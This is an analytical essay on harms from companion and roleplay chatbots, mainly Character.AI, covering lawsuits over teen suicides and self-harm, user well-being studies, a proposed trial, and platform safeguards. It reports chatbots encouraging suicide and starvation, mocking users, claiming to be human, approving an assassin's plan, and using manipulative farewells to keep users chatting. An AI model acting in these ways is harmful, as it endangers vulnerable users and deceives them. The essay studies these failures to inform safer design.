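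According to Garcia, the same character repeatedly brought the subject up after Sewell first mentioned it, and once asked whether he had a plan. When he expressed doubts, the character told him that they were no reason not to go through with it. Because a model writes each reply afresh, it can easily produce both this reply and the earlier one, which a person who cared about Sewell could hardly have done.

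The last exchange contains no word for death, so a filter that looked for words about suicide would have found nothing to block. "Come home" is an ordinary thing for a queen to write to an absent lover. Someone who had read Sewell's earlier messages might have understood what he meant. The model could have made the connection only if those messages were still in its context window, and the published excerpts don't show whether they were.

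Sewell and Juliana had also both repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks. The phrase refers to a belief, discussed in some online forums, that people can move their consciousness into a reality they prefer. Juliana discussed it with Hero, and Tech Justice Law alleges that Sewell's chatbot steered him back to it. Either could have found the idea elsewhere, but discussing it with a roleplaying chatbot is unusually risky, because a character who stays in role will naturally treat the fictional world as somewhere a person can go.

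Christine Yu Moutier, chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told The Washington Post that support from a human or a chatbot at a critical moment can tilt a person back towards living. She said a chatbot would ideally direct the user to a crisis line, a professional or a trusted adult. She thought the chatbots in the publicised cases had put their special relationship with the user ahead of keeping the person alive. Hero's appeal to work through things together, "you and I", is a good example. Its messages were kind and opposed suicide, but they presented the chatbot itself as the source of help, and it couldn't phone anyone.

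Soon after Garcia sued Character.AI, Futurism found many suicide-themed characters on the platform, some of which claimed to be skilled in preventing suicide. When reporters told one of them, "Angel to Dead", that they wanted help from humans, it responded as if offended and discouraged them from contacting a hotline (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*).

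### Characters that insist they are human

Garcia alleges that many, perhaps most, of the platform's characters claimed to be real people when users asked. She also points to details that made them seem human, such as stammering and the three dots that messaging apps show while someone is typing. She argues that Sewell was too young to understand that Daenerys wasn't real. Her evidence includes a journal entry in which he wrote that both he and the character became depressed when they were apart.

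This suggests that he thought the character had feelings, but he may not have believed that a human was typing. He used invented names and was talking to a queen with dragons. Nina called her characters "ai bots" in the same sentence where she wrote that they made her feel loved, so she knew what they were and was attached to them anyway. A character shouldn't deceive users by denying that it is a machine, but correcting the deception may not do much to weaken an attachment like Nina's.

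### The chats in Kentucky's complaint

The worst examples of outright hostility come from a lawsuit against Character.AI by Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman. He sued in January 2026 with many details redacted, and filed an unredacted version on 7 October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026), a Reuters article, describes its contents. In one chat, allegedly from 2025, a chatbot called a user who felt bad about their appearance "ugly as hell" and told them to starve themselves. Another encouraged self-harm in a user who was considering it. In March 2025, a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a chatbot had become aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill "kid" and told them to kill themselves.

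Horwitz cautions that it is unclear how the chats came about. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children but doesn't give every user's age. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, though it has said it prioritises its users' safety.

A chatbot that tells a suicidal child to die has failed whatever the circumstances, but the missing details matter because a company would have to fix each case differently. The user could have been a troubled teenager, an adult looking for a cruel scene or an investigator posing as a child. The character's creator may have written it to be vicious, like the harsh eating-disorder coaches that Graphika found, or it may have been an ordinary character that turned nasty. The user could also have asked for many versions of a reply or edited one.

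The email to the help centre is better evidence than the other two chats, because somebody objected to the reply at the time and told the company. The word "become" also suggests that the character hadn't been hostile from the start. If so, this may be persona drift rather than a bully character behaving as its creator intended.

Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't. That shows very little about 2025, because the company had since added crisis tools and closed open-ended chat to minors. Rare replies are also easy to miss. If a character gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred tries, a tester who tries 50 times has about a 60% chance of seeing none.

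Bully Xiao is the clearest example in this section of a character apparently written to be hostile and talking to a known child in distress. Its name suggests that J.F. was choosing a bully, and it insulted both him and his mother. There is no sign that it harmed him more than Shonie did.

### Violence towards others

J.F. is also the only user in these family cases who allegedly hurt someone else. In a heading above the relevant chats, his lawyers allege that Character.AI encouraged him to murder his parents, but in the text below it they claim only that a character suggested killing them might be a reasonable response to their rules. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024) reports, more mildly still, that the chatbot sympathised with children who murder their parents.

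This was an appalling thing to write to an angry boy complaining about his screen time, but it fell short of telling him to kill. Both of J.F.'s known attacks on his mother happened when she took his phone. His lawyers did not date the chat about murder in their written account, so it could have come before or after the attacks. They say he had never been violent before he used the app.

The users in these family cases were children, whose parents brought the cases, but adults have been involved in serious cases too. Jaswant Singh Chail was 19 when he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, his chatbot girlfriend on the companion app Replika. When he told the chatbot that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In October 2023, a London judge found that Chail had been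 psychotic when he committed the offence and sentenced him to nine years. Sarai was another affectionate character, and its approval resembles the easy agreement in J.F.'s chats. It is hard to say how much that approval added to Chail's determination.

### Causation

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often a product hurts people. Mealey's *Character Technologies Facing 3 More Suits Over Chatbots' Harm To Minors* (2025) counted six known cases by September 2025, on a platform with millions of users. The Social Media Victims Law Center represented the families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, so similar wording in their complaints isn't independent confirmation of their claims.

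If two million teenagers use a platform, and 5 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to it, about 100 of its users will die by suicide in an average year. Some of them will have mentioned suicide to a character, because people tell characters what is on their minds. A few transcripts of users discussing suicide before their deaths would therefore exist whether the platform was dangerous, harmless or even slightly helpful. Lawsuits also leave out the cases in which a character persuaded a teenager to call a friend.

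A single case can still show how a chatbot might have contributed to a death, but the order of events matters. In Garcia's account, Sewell became ill after he began using the app. He started in April 2023, was withdrawn by May or June, and was diagnosed late in the year. But the dates would look the same if he was already becoming depressed and spent more time with the queen character as a result. Both could also be true. Late nights on the app may have exhausted him, which would worsen his mood and schoolwork and lead him to return to the app for comfort.

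Juliana was feeling isolated before she confided in Hero. J.F. had struggled at school years earlier, although his family say he was thriving at home by the time he found the app. Earlier trouble makes it harder to tell what the chats added, but it doesn't rule out harm from them. The people most likely to confide in a character are also the most likely to be hurt by a bad reply.

Three of the crises came after a parent took away a phone or cut off access. Sewell died five days after losing his phone, Nina attempted suicide after losing access to the app, and J.F. attacked his mother while she was taking his phone. The families treat this as evidence of dependence, and it probably is, at least in part. Sewell tried to get back to Character.AI through his mother's Kindle and her work computer, which suggests he depended on the app rather than on his phone. But losing a phone also means quarreling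 with parents and having less contact with friends, either of which can be hard on a teenager who is already unwell.

Montoya said that Juliana's messages to Hero were like telling a wall, since nobody was there to hear her. If that is right, the chatbot may not have made Juliana suicidal, but no person knew that she was, and a system that alerted someone might have saved her. Her parents' lawyers make the stronger allegation that the app cut her off from people she would otherwise have told. The chats that The Washington Post describes support Montoya's account better than the lawyers' allegation, because they show repeated warnings that reached no person, alongside some advice to talk to other people.

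Complete logs could settle several of these points. Comparing the dates of J.F.'s chats with Shonie to the dates on the photographs of his injuries could show whether she introduced him to self-harm. The logs could also show who first mentioned suicide in Sewell's chats, how his hours of chatting changed as his mood got worse, and whether he had better conversations that nobody has quoted. Garcia found the word "edited" under some of the replies Sewell received, and she can't tell whether the originals were more or less harmful. J.F.'s parents captured only a fraction of his chats, and he refuses to unlock his tablet.

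A complete record of the chats would be far better than the excerpts now available, though it would leave out what happened at school and at home, and it couldn't show what Sewell would have done if Daenerys had answered differently. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the company still holds a large volume of private conversations with children and adults. A trial might have brought the relevant ones into open court, where experts for both sides could have examined them.

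## What studies of users show about sustained use

Adults who use Character.AI mainly for companionship report lower well-being than people who use it for other reasons. The evidence that the chats make them feel worse is much less clear. Researchers who followed users for a year found only small effects, and trials lasting a few weeks have given mixed results.

### Character.AI users and their chats

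In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. They averaged six answers into a well-being score, covering life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. An intensity score combined the time people spent chatting, the number of characters they talked to and how attached they felt. They also collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 of the participants.

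Only 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main reason for using the platform. After adjusting for intensity of use, age and several other differences, the researchers found that these users' well-being was 0.48 lower than other users', probably about half a point on the survey's scale. Companionship use was also associated with lower well-being when the researchers identified it from people's descriptions of the relationship or from the donated chats.

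Among people who used the chatbots mainly for reasons other than companionship, each standard deviation of extra intensity was associated with a well-being score 0.30 higher. Among companionship users, the increase was 0.31 smaller, which left practically no association. Companionship users therefore scored only 0.09 lower than the other group when use was light (one standard deviation below average intensity), but 0.71 lower when it was heavy (one above).

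In these figures, heavy companionship users felt about as good as light ones, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that companionship use goes with lower well-being particularly when it is intense. The gap between companionship users and everyone else widened with heavier use because heavy use went with higher well-being among everyone else. The widening was statistically significant only when the researchers measured companionship use by people's stated main reason for using chatbots, not with the other two measures.

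Companionship users who confided more in characters tended to have lower well-being, but again only when companionship users were identified by their stated main reason for using the chatbots. People may well confide more because they are already distressed, since 18% of the most revealing conversations involved suicidal thoughts.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to choose companionship. In a model that included the number of close friends and relatives, but not intensity, the gap in well-being was only 0.22. So part of the difference between companionship users and everyone else probably comes from their lives outside the app.

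### The same platform a year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users, probably including many from the earlier study. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. Those who had chatted most intensively at the start tended to continue, and they later used characters more for companionship.

How intensively people chatted at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. But people who were still heavily engaged by then had slightly lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial well-being. Through this continued engagement, each additional standard deviation of intensity at the first survey was associated with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower at the second.

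The researchers suspected that time with characters was replacing time with people. At the second survey, users one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation of in-person time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being, so the implied loss of well-being from less in-person time was 0.17 × 0.14, or about 0.02 standard deviations. That average effect is tiny, but a few people could still have been badly affected.

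The researchers measured in-person time only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether it fell before or after the chatting increased. The results would fit just as well if some users first saw fewer people, for example because their closest friends had moved away, and then felt worse and chatted more.

Almost 63% of the original sample didn't answer the second survey, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but this can't show what happened to people who found a partner and lost interest, or who became too unwell to respond.

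Heavy use was associated with higher well-being in the 2025 survey, but continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being in the follow-up. The follow-up is better evidence because it accounts for how each person felt at the start.

### Trials lasting weeks

A randomised trial can test whether chatbot use affects people's social lives, rather than the reverse, because chance decides who chats. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot with people who played word games, both for at least ten minutes on most days over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

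The chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others, scoring 1.95 after a week compared with 1.46 in the word-game group. This could be a benefit, if the conversations made people more sociable, or it could mean that the chatbot left them wanting real company. Participants used the chatbot for ten minutes a day, much less than the 80 to 120 minutes that Character.AI's executives reported for their average user.

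In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others (a coefficient of −0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (−0.16). They also met more people and spent more time socialising.

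This is the best evidence here that a chatbot can affect loneliness, but 84.4% of the participants mostly used AI for practical tasks. Some said they had asked other people for help when they couldn't use it. Someone who gives up a roleplay about a court poisoner has no obvious reason to call a friend instead. However, *Digital Companionship* (2025) found a surprising overlap between the personalities and mental health of ChatGPT and Replika users, so results from one group may still be informative about the other.

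### The Gallup study

In Gallup's study of 16 countries, 15- to 22-year-olds who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gault quotes the researchers as saying they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link.

Even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness, users could be lonelier than non-users because lonely people were more likely to try them. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that 45% of the lonely ones try an AI companion compared with 28% of the rest. That makes 135 lonely users and 196 others, so about 33% of the whole group use one, the same share as in Gallup's study. About 41% of the users would be lonely, compared with 25% of the non-users.

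Companion chatbots could reduce loneliness and their users could still be lonelier on average than non-users. Similarly, people who take painkillers are in more pain on average than people who don't, even if the painkillers work well. A third factor could also contribute to both loneliness and chatbot use. For example, a teenager who has just moved to a new town may be lonely and have free evenings to try a chatbot.

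About 93% of the young people in the study had at least one strong friendship in person, so it doesn't suggest that AI has replaced friendship for most young people. In most countries, those with AI companions were more likely to rate that relationship as medium quality than as high or low. Ratings varied a lot between countries, with nearly half of Australians who had an AI friend calling the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. A survey that followed the same people for a year or two could test whether loneliness or companion use tends to come first.

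### Benefits

Users' accounts are mostly favourable. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) analysed what users of companion chatbots wrote about how the relationship had affected them. Of these users, 82% described only good effects and 5% only bad ones. Some said their chatbots had taught them to communicate better. Others had started using one after a bereavement or because they had trouble with human relationships. The sample presumably missed people who had disliked the experience and left.

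There is also experimental evidence of benefit. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, draw on an earlier study of loneliness in which 314 people talked with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. They report that such conversations can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard.

This is compatible with the poorer results over longer periods. Someone can feel less lonely after a conversation and still see their friends less often by the end of the year. The Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed reported emotional support and better moods, but also excessive use and social withdrawal.

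People who value roleplay often give reasons that a loneliness score doesn't measure. Kieserman and colleagues found that many users come for the story itself, and that some use roleplay to write or to practise difficult situations. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on an American survey, lists amusement, personal advice and company when lonely among the uses of AI companions. An enjoyable conversation does the user some good even if their loneliness score stays the same. The parents and experts interviewed by Yu and colleagues thought that young people could learn about healthy behaviour and social boundaries from age-appropriate conversations.

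### Dependence and withdrawal

Studies of dependence rely heavily on Reddit. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues analysed 318 posts from a Character.AI forum by users who said they were 13 to 17 (*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, 2025). The teenagers had often started using characters for comfort or creative play. Some said they later lost sleep, did worse at school and became distant from the people around them.

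The researchers compared these accounts with six signs of behavioural addiction and found examples of all six. In such an addiction, the activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), changes their mood, and takes more and more time to have the same effect (tolerance). Stopping makes them feel bad (withdrawal), the activity interferes with the rest of their life (conflict), and they return to it after trying to quit (relapse).

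These posts show that some teenagers have serious trouble stopping. They can't be used to estimate how many, because the researchers found them by searching a forum of more than 2.5 million members for words such as "addict", "craving" and "quit".

The word "withdrawal" can also cover quite different experiences. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a socially isolated user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion colder, the user felt rejected, grieved for it and stopped using it. The user had clearly become attached, but their reaction was closer to losing a friend than to being unable to quit.

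Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, separated roleplay from companionship, which few studies do. They analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums and found people addicted to escapist roleplay, to a chatbot's companionship, or to endlessly looking things up. In all three groups, chatbots gave people exactly what they wanted with very little effort on their part.

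What helps users recover may depend on whether they miss the story or a particular companion. Replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed to help most in the roleplay cases. This is plausible because a novel or a game can provide some of what a story offers, whereas someone who misses a particular companion may not want a substitute. But the evidence is only users' own accounts of what worked, and nobody assigned them to different remedies.

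Teenagers in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues often cut down when they noticed the harm or got busier offline. Others left because new restrictions made the platform annoying. A change that drives away users who enjoy a character in moderation may therefore also help a few who can't stop.

### Replies that discourage leaving

Some characters make it harder for users to log off. De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times per app, and two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

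| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average rate of manipulative replies was 31.2% across all the apps, or 37.4% excluding Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer or pressed the user to answer a question. About 13% described physical or coercive restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

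The researchers treat these replies as companies' way of keeping people on their apps, but the test can't show who was responsible. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they chose popular characters at random, and a possessive boyfriend character that won't let the user leave may only reflect its creator's definition. Chai, which had openly trained its models for engagement, did better on the test than the other four commercial apps. Flourish's score shows that a company can avoid the problem.

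Character.AI's responsibility is clearer for the warning on its account-deletion screen, because no character's creator wrote it. Shen and colleagues quote the warning from 2025, which said the user would lose "the love that we shared".

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

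| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hints that she has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Pleads that she needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five replies worked, and the differences were statistically significant. The most effective one produced about 16 times as many extra messages as an ordinary goodbye, but an ordinary goodbye produced very few, and the reply kept people for only 82 seconds longer on average. The participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has spent months with a character might find her pleas much harder to ignore, or might no longer take them seriously.

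The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the other replies often made them angry enough to write back. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. In 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and more than two in five replied politely. Some reassured Jessie that she had been good company.

Only users who say goodbye can receive these replies. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, but the share rose above half in the longest conversations. The most absorbed users are therefore the most likely to encounter the tactic.

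Manipulative farewells may not benefit app makers in the long run. In a further experiment by the same researchers, these farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, and needy and coercive replies had the strongest effect.

### Dark characters and kind ones

None of these studies compares the effects of dark and kind characters. Zhang and colleagues found risky or dark roleplay in 30.7% of the donated sessions. They examined how well-being related to companionship, intensity and disclosure, but didn't report whether people with more dark sessions felt better or worse.

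Roleplay is hard to separate from companionship. More than half of the people who said they used Character.AI mainly for entertainment described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "emotional support". The researchers also found emotional support in 80.3% of sessions and dark roleplay in 30.7%. These add up to 111%, so at least 11% of sessions, and more than a third of the dark ones, must have contained both.

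A user might plot a fictional murder with Maren, a court poisoner played by a chatbot, and then tell her about a bad day at work. If that user became lonelier over the year, a survey couldn't show whether the murder plot, the comfort she offered or the hours spent chatting contributed.

### A study that could separate them

A randomised trial could separate the effects of the character's nature from those of the chat's purpose by varying each independently. It would have four chat groups and a fifth group that gave up character chats.

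| | Dark character | Kind character |
|---|---|---|
| Story roleplay | Maren poisons the duke's enemies, and the user plays his steward | Maren is the duke's physician, and the user plays his steward |
| Companionship | Maren is a jealous, belittling partner who asks about the user's own day | Maren is a considerate partner who asks about the user's own day |

All four versions of Maren should run on the same model, with the same filters and equally detailed definitions. Otherwise, the dark version might just be better written. Participants could choose from several matched characters, since few people would enjoy talking for months to a single character created by a stranger.

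For safety, the researchers should recruit only adults who already use both dark and kind characters, and exclude anyone with recent suicidal thoughts. A clinician should be able to withdraw a participant at any time. The results might not apply to people who had never wanted a cruel companion, but assigning them one would be hard to justify.

Twelve weeks would be a reasonable length for the trial, four times as long as the word-game trial but short enough to keep most people involved. Another survey three months later could show whether any effects lasted. The main outcomes should be loneliness and time spent with other people, because someone can feel lonely in company or contented alone. The researchers could use the 1-to-4 loneliness scale and the measure of compulsive use from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which describes a trial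 of general chatbot use. They should also record sleep, mood and enjoyment.

Dependence would be easier to judge from behaviour than from forum posts. At the end of the twelve-week study, participants could agree to stop using the chatbots for seven days, and the researchers could count how many went back early and ask how they had felt.

The trial would have to be large. Its most interesting question is whether darkness matters more in companionship than in a story, which means comparing one difference with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a contrast of 0.2 standard deviations, using the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm, each group would need

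n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 784 people

Five groups of that size would total 3,920 participants, so researchers would have to recruit about 5,200 if a quarter dropped out. Recruiting that many people is expensive for a university, but a platform with millions of users would need only a small fraction of them.

Participants wouldn't always stick to their roles, and some in the story groups would start confiding in Maren. Comparisons should still use the original groups, because people who break the rules may differ from those who follow them. The researchers could use the chat logs to measure how often stories had turned into companionship.

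The trial couldn't answer the question that worries parents most, because no responsible researcher would assign a 14-year-old to a chatbot playing an abusive partner. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, which offers a partial alternative. Researchers could compare users who were just under 18 at the time with those who had just turned 18, and sort both groups by the characters they had talked to most. They would need the company's records and the users' consent. They would also need evidence recorded before the change, such as school attendance, because it is too late to measure how lonely those teenagers were then.

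## Safeguards inside the products

Some safeguards on character platforms apply before the user types anything, and others apply only after the model has given a bad reply. Developers can make the model itself more cautious, with training methods such as SaRFT or with activation capping, but most of the measures companies have announced are checks and warnings added around the model. Nearly all the public evidence about how well these measures work comes from Character.AI.

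### Before the first message

Platforms usually check a new user's age by asking for a date of birth. Character.AI relied on this check alone until late 2025, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), so a 12-year-old who entered a false birth year could open an adult account. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that the company then introduced a program that estimates age partly from the types of character a user chooses. Adults whom the program mistook for minors could show identification, according to Techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, which reprints an article from The Verge.

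A child who talks only to cartoon heroes should be easy to spot this way. But the program may mistake a 15-year-old who prefers mafia bosses for an adult, or an adult who likes school romances for a minor. Suppose 2 million of a platform's 20 million users are under 18, and the program recognises 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. It would miss 200,000 minors and wrongly flag 900,000 adults, so a third of the people it flagged would be adults.

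Some of those adults will refuse to prove their age. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) describes one companion user who supported age limits but thought attaching names and birth dates to accounts violated people's privacy. Another participant, who worked with teenagers, doubted that the checks would work: "They will find a way."

Even a weak age check puts some children off. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), a study of how children get around age checks on social media, quotes two 13-year-old girls who didn't attempt one. One wasn't sure her parents would allow a face scan, and the other thought she wouldn't look old enough.

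Platforms also remove characters that break their rules, usually after a banned word or a complaint draws attention to them. Character.AI banned sexual harassment and content that glorifies self-harm, but Futurism found a character called "Your Uncle", publicly described as someone who "always tries to force himself upon you". The character had more than 80,000 conversations and was still available after reporters told the company about it. But after Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter in 2025, Character.AI said it had removed Disney's characters.

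Warnings on a character's page or above the chat are always shown. Character.AI tells users that characters aren't real people, and adds a stronger notice to characters that call themselves therapists or doctors. People tend to stop noticing text that never changes, and a character can contradict it by claiming to be human. The parents and experts in the study by Yu and colleagues wanted something more specific, such as a card that lists the character's age, values and likely behaviour. A platform could fill in part of this card with a classifier that flags unsafe characters, though the flag would probably attract some teenagers.

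### During the conversation

When an input or output filter finds something forbidden, the user may see a blocked message, a warning or a reply that stops mid-sentence. Filters are better at recognising explicit words than meaning that builds up over several messages, and they can act too late. The Kentucky Attorney General cites a 2024 test in which a character encouraged a user who said they were 16 to diet dangerously. A warning appeared only afterwards, and the conversation continued.

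According to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, keywords related to suicide or self-harm trigger Character.AI's helpline pop-up. Users can close it and keep chatting, as researchers for the television programme *60 Minutes* did in 2025. That isn't always a failure, because someone may keep the number and still want to talk, and locking them out could leave them with no one to talk to.

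Offering no help at all is worse. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes tests in which a language model played people in crisis. In one, an elderly widow told a "Friend" character, apparently on Character.AI, about her preparations for suicide, and the character called the preparations "loving" and "beautiful". When a middle-aged man disclosed warning signs, the same character responded with narration about someone's chest tightening. It never offered either of them a crisis line, even over 20 turns with the widow. These cases are examples of failures and don't show how common they are.

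A chatbot can also break character and speak plainly. This safeguard usually depends on the model recognising that something is wrong, so it fails when the model mistakes a real disclosure for fiction. Chatbots handle real disclosures unreliably even when they aren't playing a villain. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 69 real messages in which people expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the person's pain 66.2% of the time, but discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help only 56.4% of the time. When people expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts twice as often as they discouraged them (33.3% and 16.7%).

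Time reminders depend only on how long someone has been chatting. Character.AI notifies users after an hour, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. The notice doesn't end the conversation. It is also based on the length of a single session, so someone who chatted for 20 minutes six times a day would spend two hours on the service and might never see it.

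### Parents and moderators

In March 2025 Character.AI introduced Parental Insights, a weekly report on a child's average daily use, favourite characters and time with each one. THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) notes that the report leaves out the conversations. A report on Juliana Peralta would have listed the friendly character Hero, which would have alarmed few parents. Children could also avoid the reports by changing the email address on their account, according to press coverage that the Kentucky Attorney General cites.

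Leaving out the conversations protects teenagers' privacy. The people Yu and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much parents should know. Experts preferred to alert someone only in a crisis. Parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, and wanted advice on how to discuss them. That advice could matter a great deal, since three of the crises in the families' lawsuits followed a sudden loss of access.

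OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and Common Sense Media found that most of its special safeguards failed. *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the service didn't alert parents when users talked about self-harm and suicide. Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT a moderate risk in 2025, but ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that the group considered the new product an "unacceptable risk" to children.

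Human reviewers see only what software or users flag. The user who emailed Character.AI's help centre about an abusive chatbot got an automated reply promising to look into it. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company also gave internal risk scores to users it had flagged. This suggests it had some way of identifying people in trouble, but not that a person then read their chats or helped them. According to *60 Minutes*, Juliana had mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times, and the app never told her parents.

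Reviewing flagged chats on a large service takes many people. If Character.AI's software flagged one in 100,000 of its roughly one billion daily queries, reviewers would have about 10,000 cases a day. At five minutes each, those cases would take 833 hours, which is a full eight-hour day for about 104 people. Cases where a reviewer had to read weeks of a story to understand one line would take much longer.

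### Character.AI's changes for teenagers

The company introduced its main protections in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Suicide prevention pop-up, hourly reminder, revised disclaimer and a model adjusted for minors |
| December 2024 | Minors limited to characters that staff had reviewed, and no longer able to publish their own |
| March 2025 | Weekly reports for parents |
| 29 October 2025 | Two-hour daily limit for minors, and an announcement that their open-ended chats would end |
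| 25 November 2025 | End of open-ended chat for users under 18 |
| 2026 | More help for users who express suicidal thoughts, closer monitoring and a way to block other users |

The separate teenage model was meant to keep characters away from romance and other sensitive subjects. TechRadar reports that teenagers could also no longer edit characters' replies, which closed an easy way around the model's limits. ParentsTogether Action found many harmful replies after these changes, but there was no similar test from before them, so the new model may have reduced the problem without solving it.

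Character.AI said it ended the chats altogether because regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A filter can remove a sexual message, but it does little about a teenager who spends every evening talking to a polite character.

Fortune (2025) reports that the company planned to let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with characters instead. They could also reread old chats. In Stories, a teenager sets up a scene between characters, which is closer to reading fiction than to having a companion. Kentucky alleges that these scenes included explicit relationships and violence. If so, Stories made attachment less likely but left some of the dark material available.

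Child safety advocates praised the decision, although Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that people immediately questioned the age checks. The *60 Minutes* researchers got in by giving a false age after the announcement, though possibly before the restriction took effect. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, also says they still get in, but its evidence is anecdotal.

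There is no public count of the minors who remained. SiliconANGLE expected about 10% of the company's 20 million users to leave. Giella's figure from a year later, 2.1 million American accounts in minors' names, may include abandoned accounts and those of teenagers who only use Stories. It leaves out minors who gave a false age, the group most likely to have kept chatting. The company could have estimated their number by asking a random sample of users who said they were adults to verify their ages, though many of the minors would presumably have refused.

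The 2026 measures are even harder to judge. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, describes the platform as having messages and group chats between users. Blocking helps with harassment by other users but does nothing about a cruel character. Character.AI doesn't appear to have published results for its new crisis tools, such as how often they missed a suicidal message or whether users contacted anyone for help.

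### "I want to die", said to a cruel character

Suppose a user is playing Aldric, the duke's steward, who is about to hang for a murder committed by Maren, the chatbot's character. The user writes, "I want to die." The user may be speaking as Aldric or for themselves, because some people use a character to say what they can't say as themselves. Maren is defined as despising weakness, so a model that only stays in character may mock him or encourage him to die. A platform has at least four better options.

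| Response | What the user might see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't help with that request." | Treats a cry for help as a forbidden request |
| Blocked message | "This message breaks our rules." | Teaches the user to hide what they mean |
| In-character reply | "Not under my roof. Go and wake someone who loves you." | The user may take it as part of the story |
| Brief step out | "Pausing the story. Is this you or Aldric? If it's you, please contact a crisis line or someone you trust now." | Interrupts the scene if Aldric was speaking |

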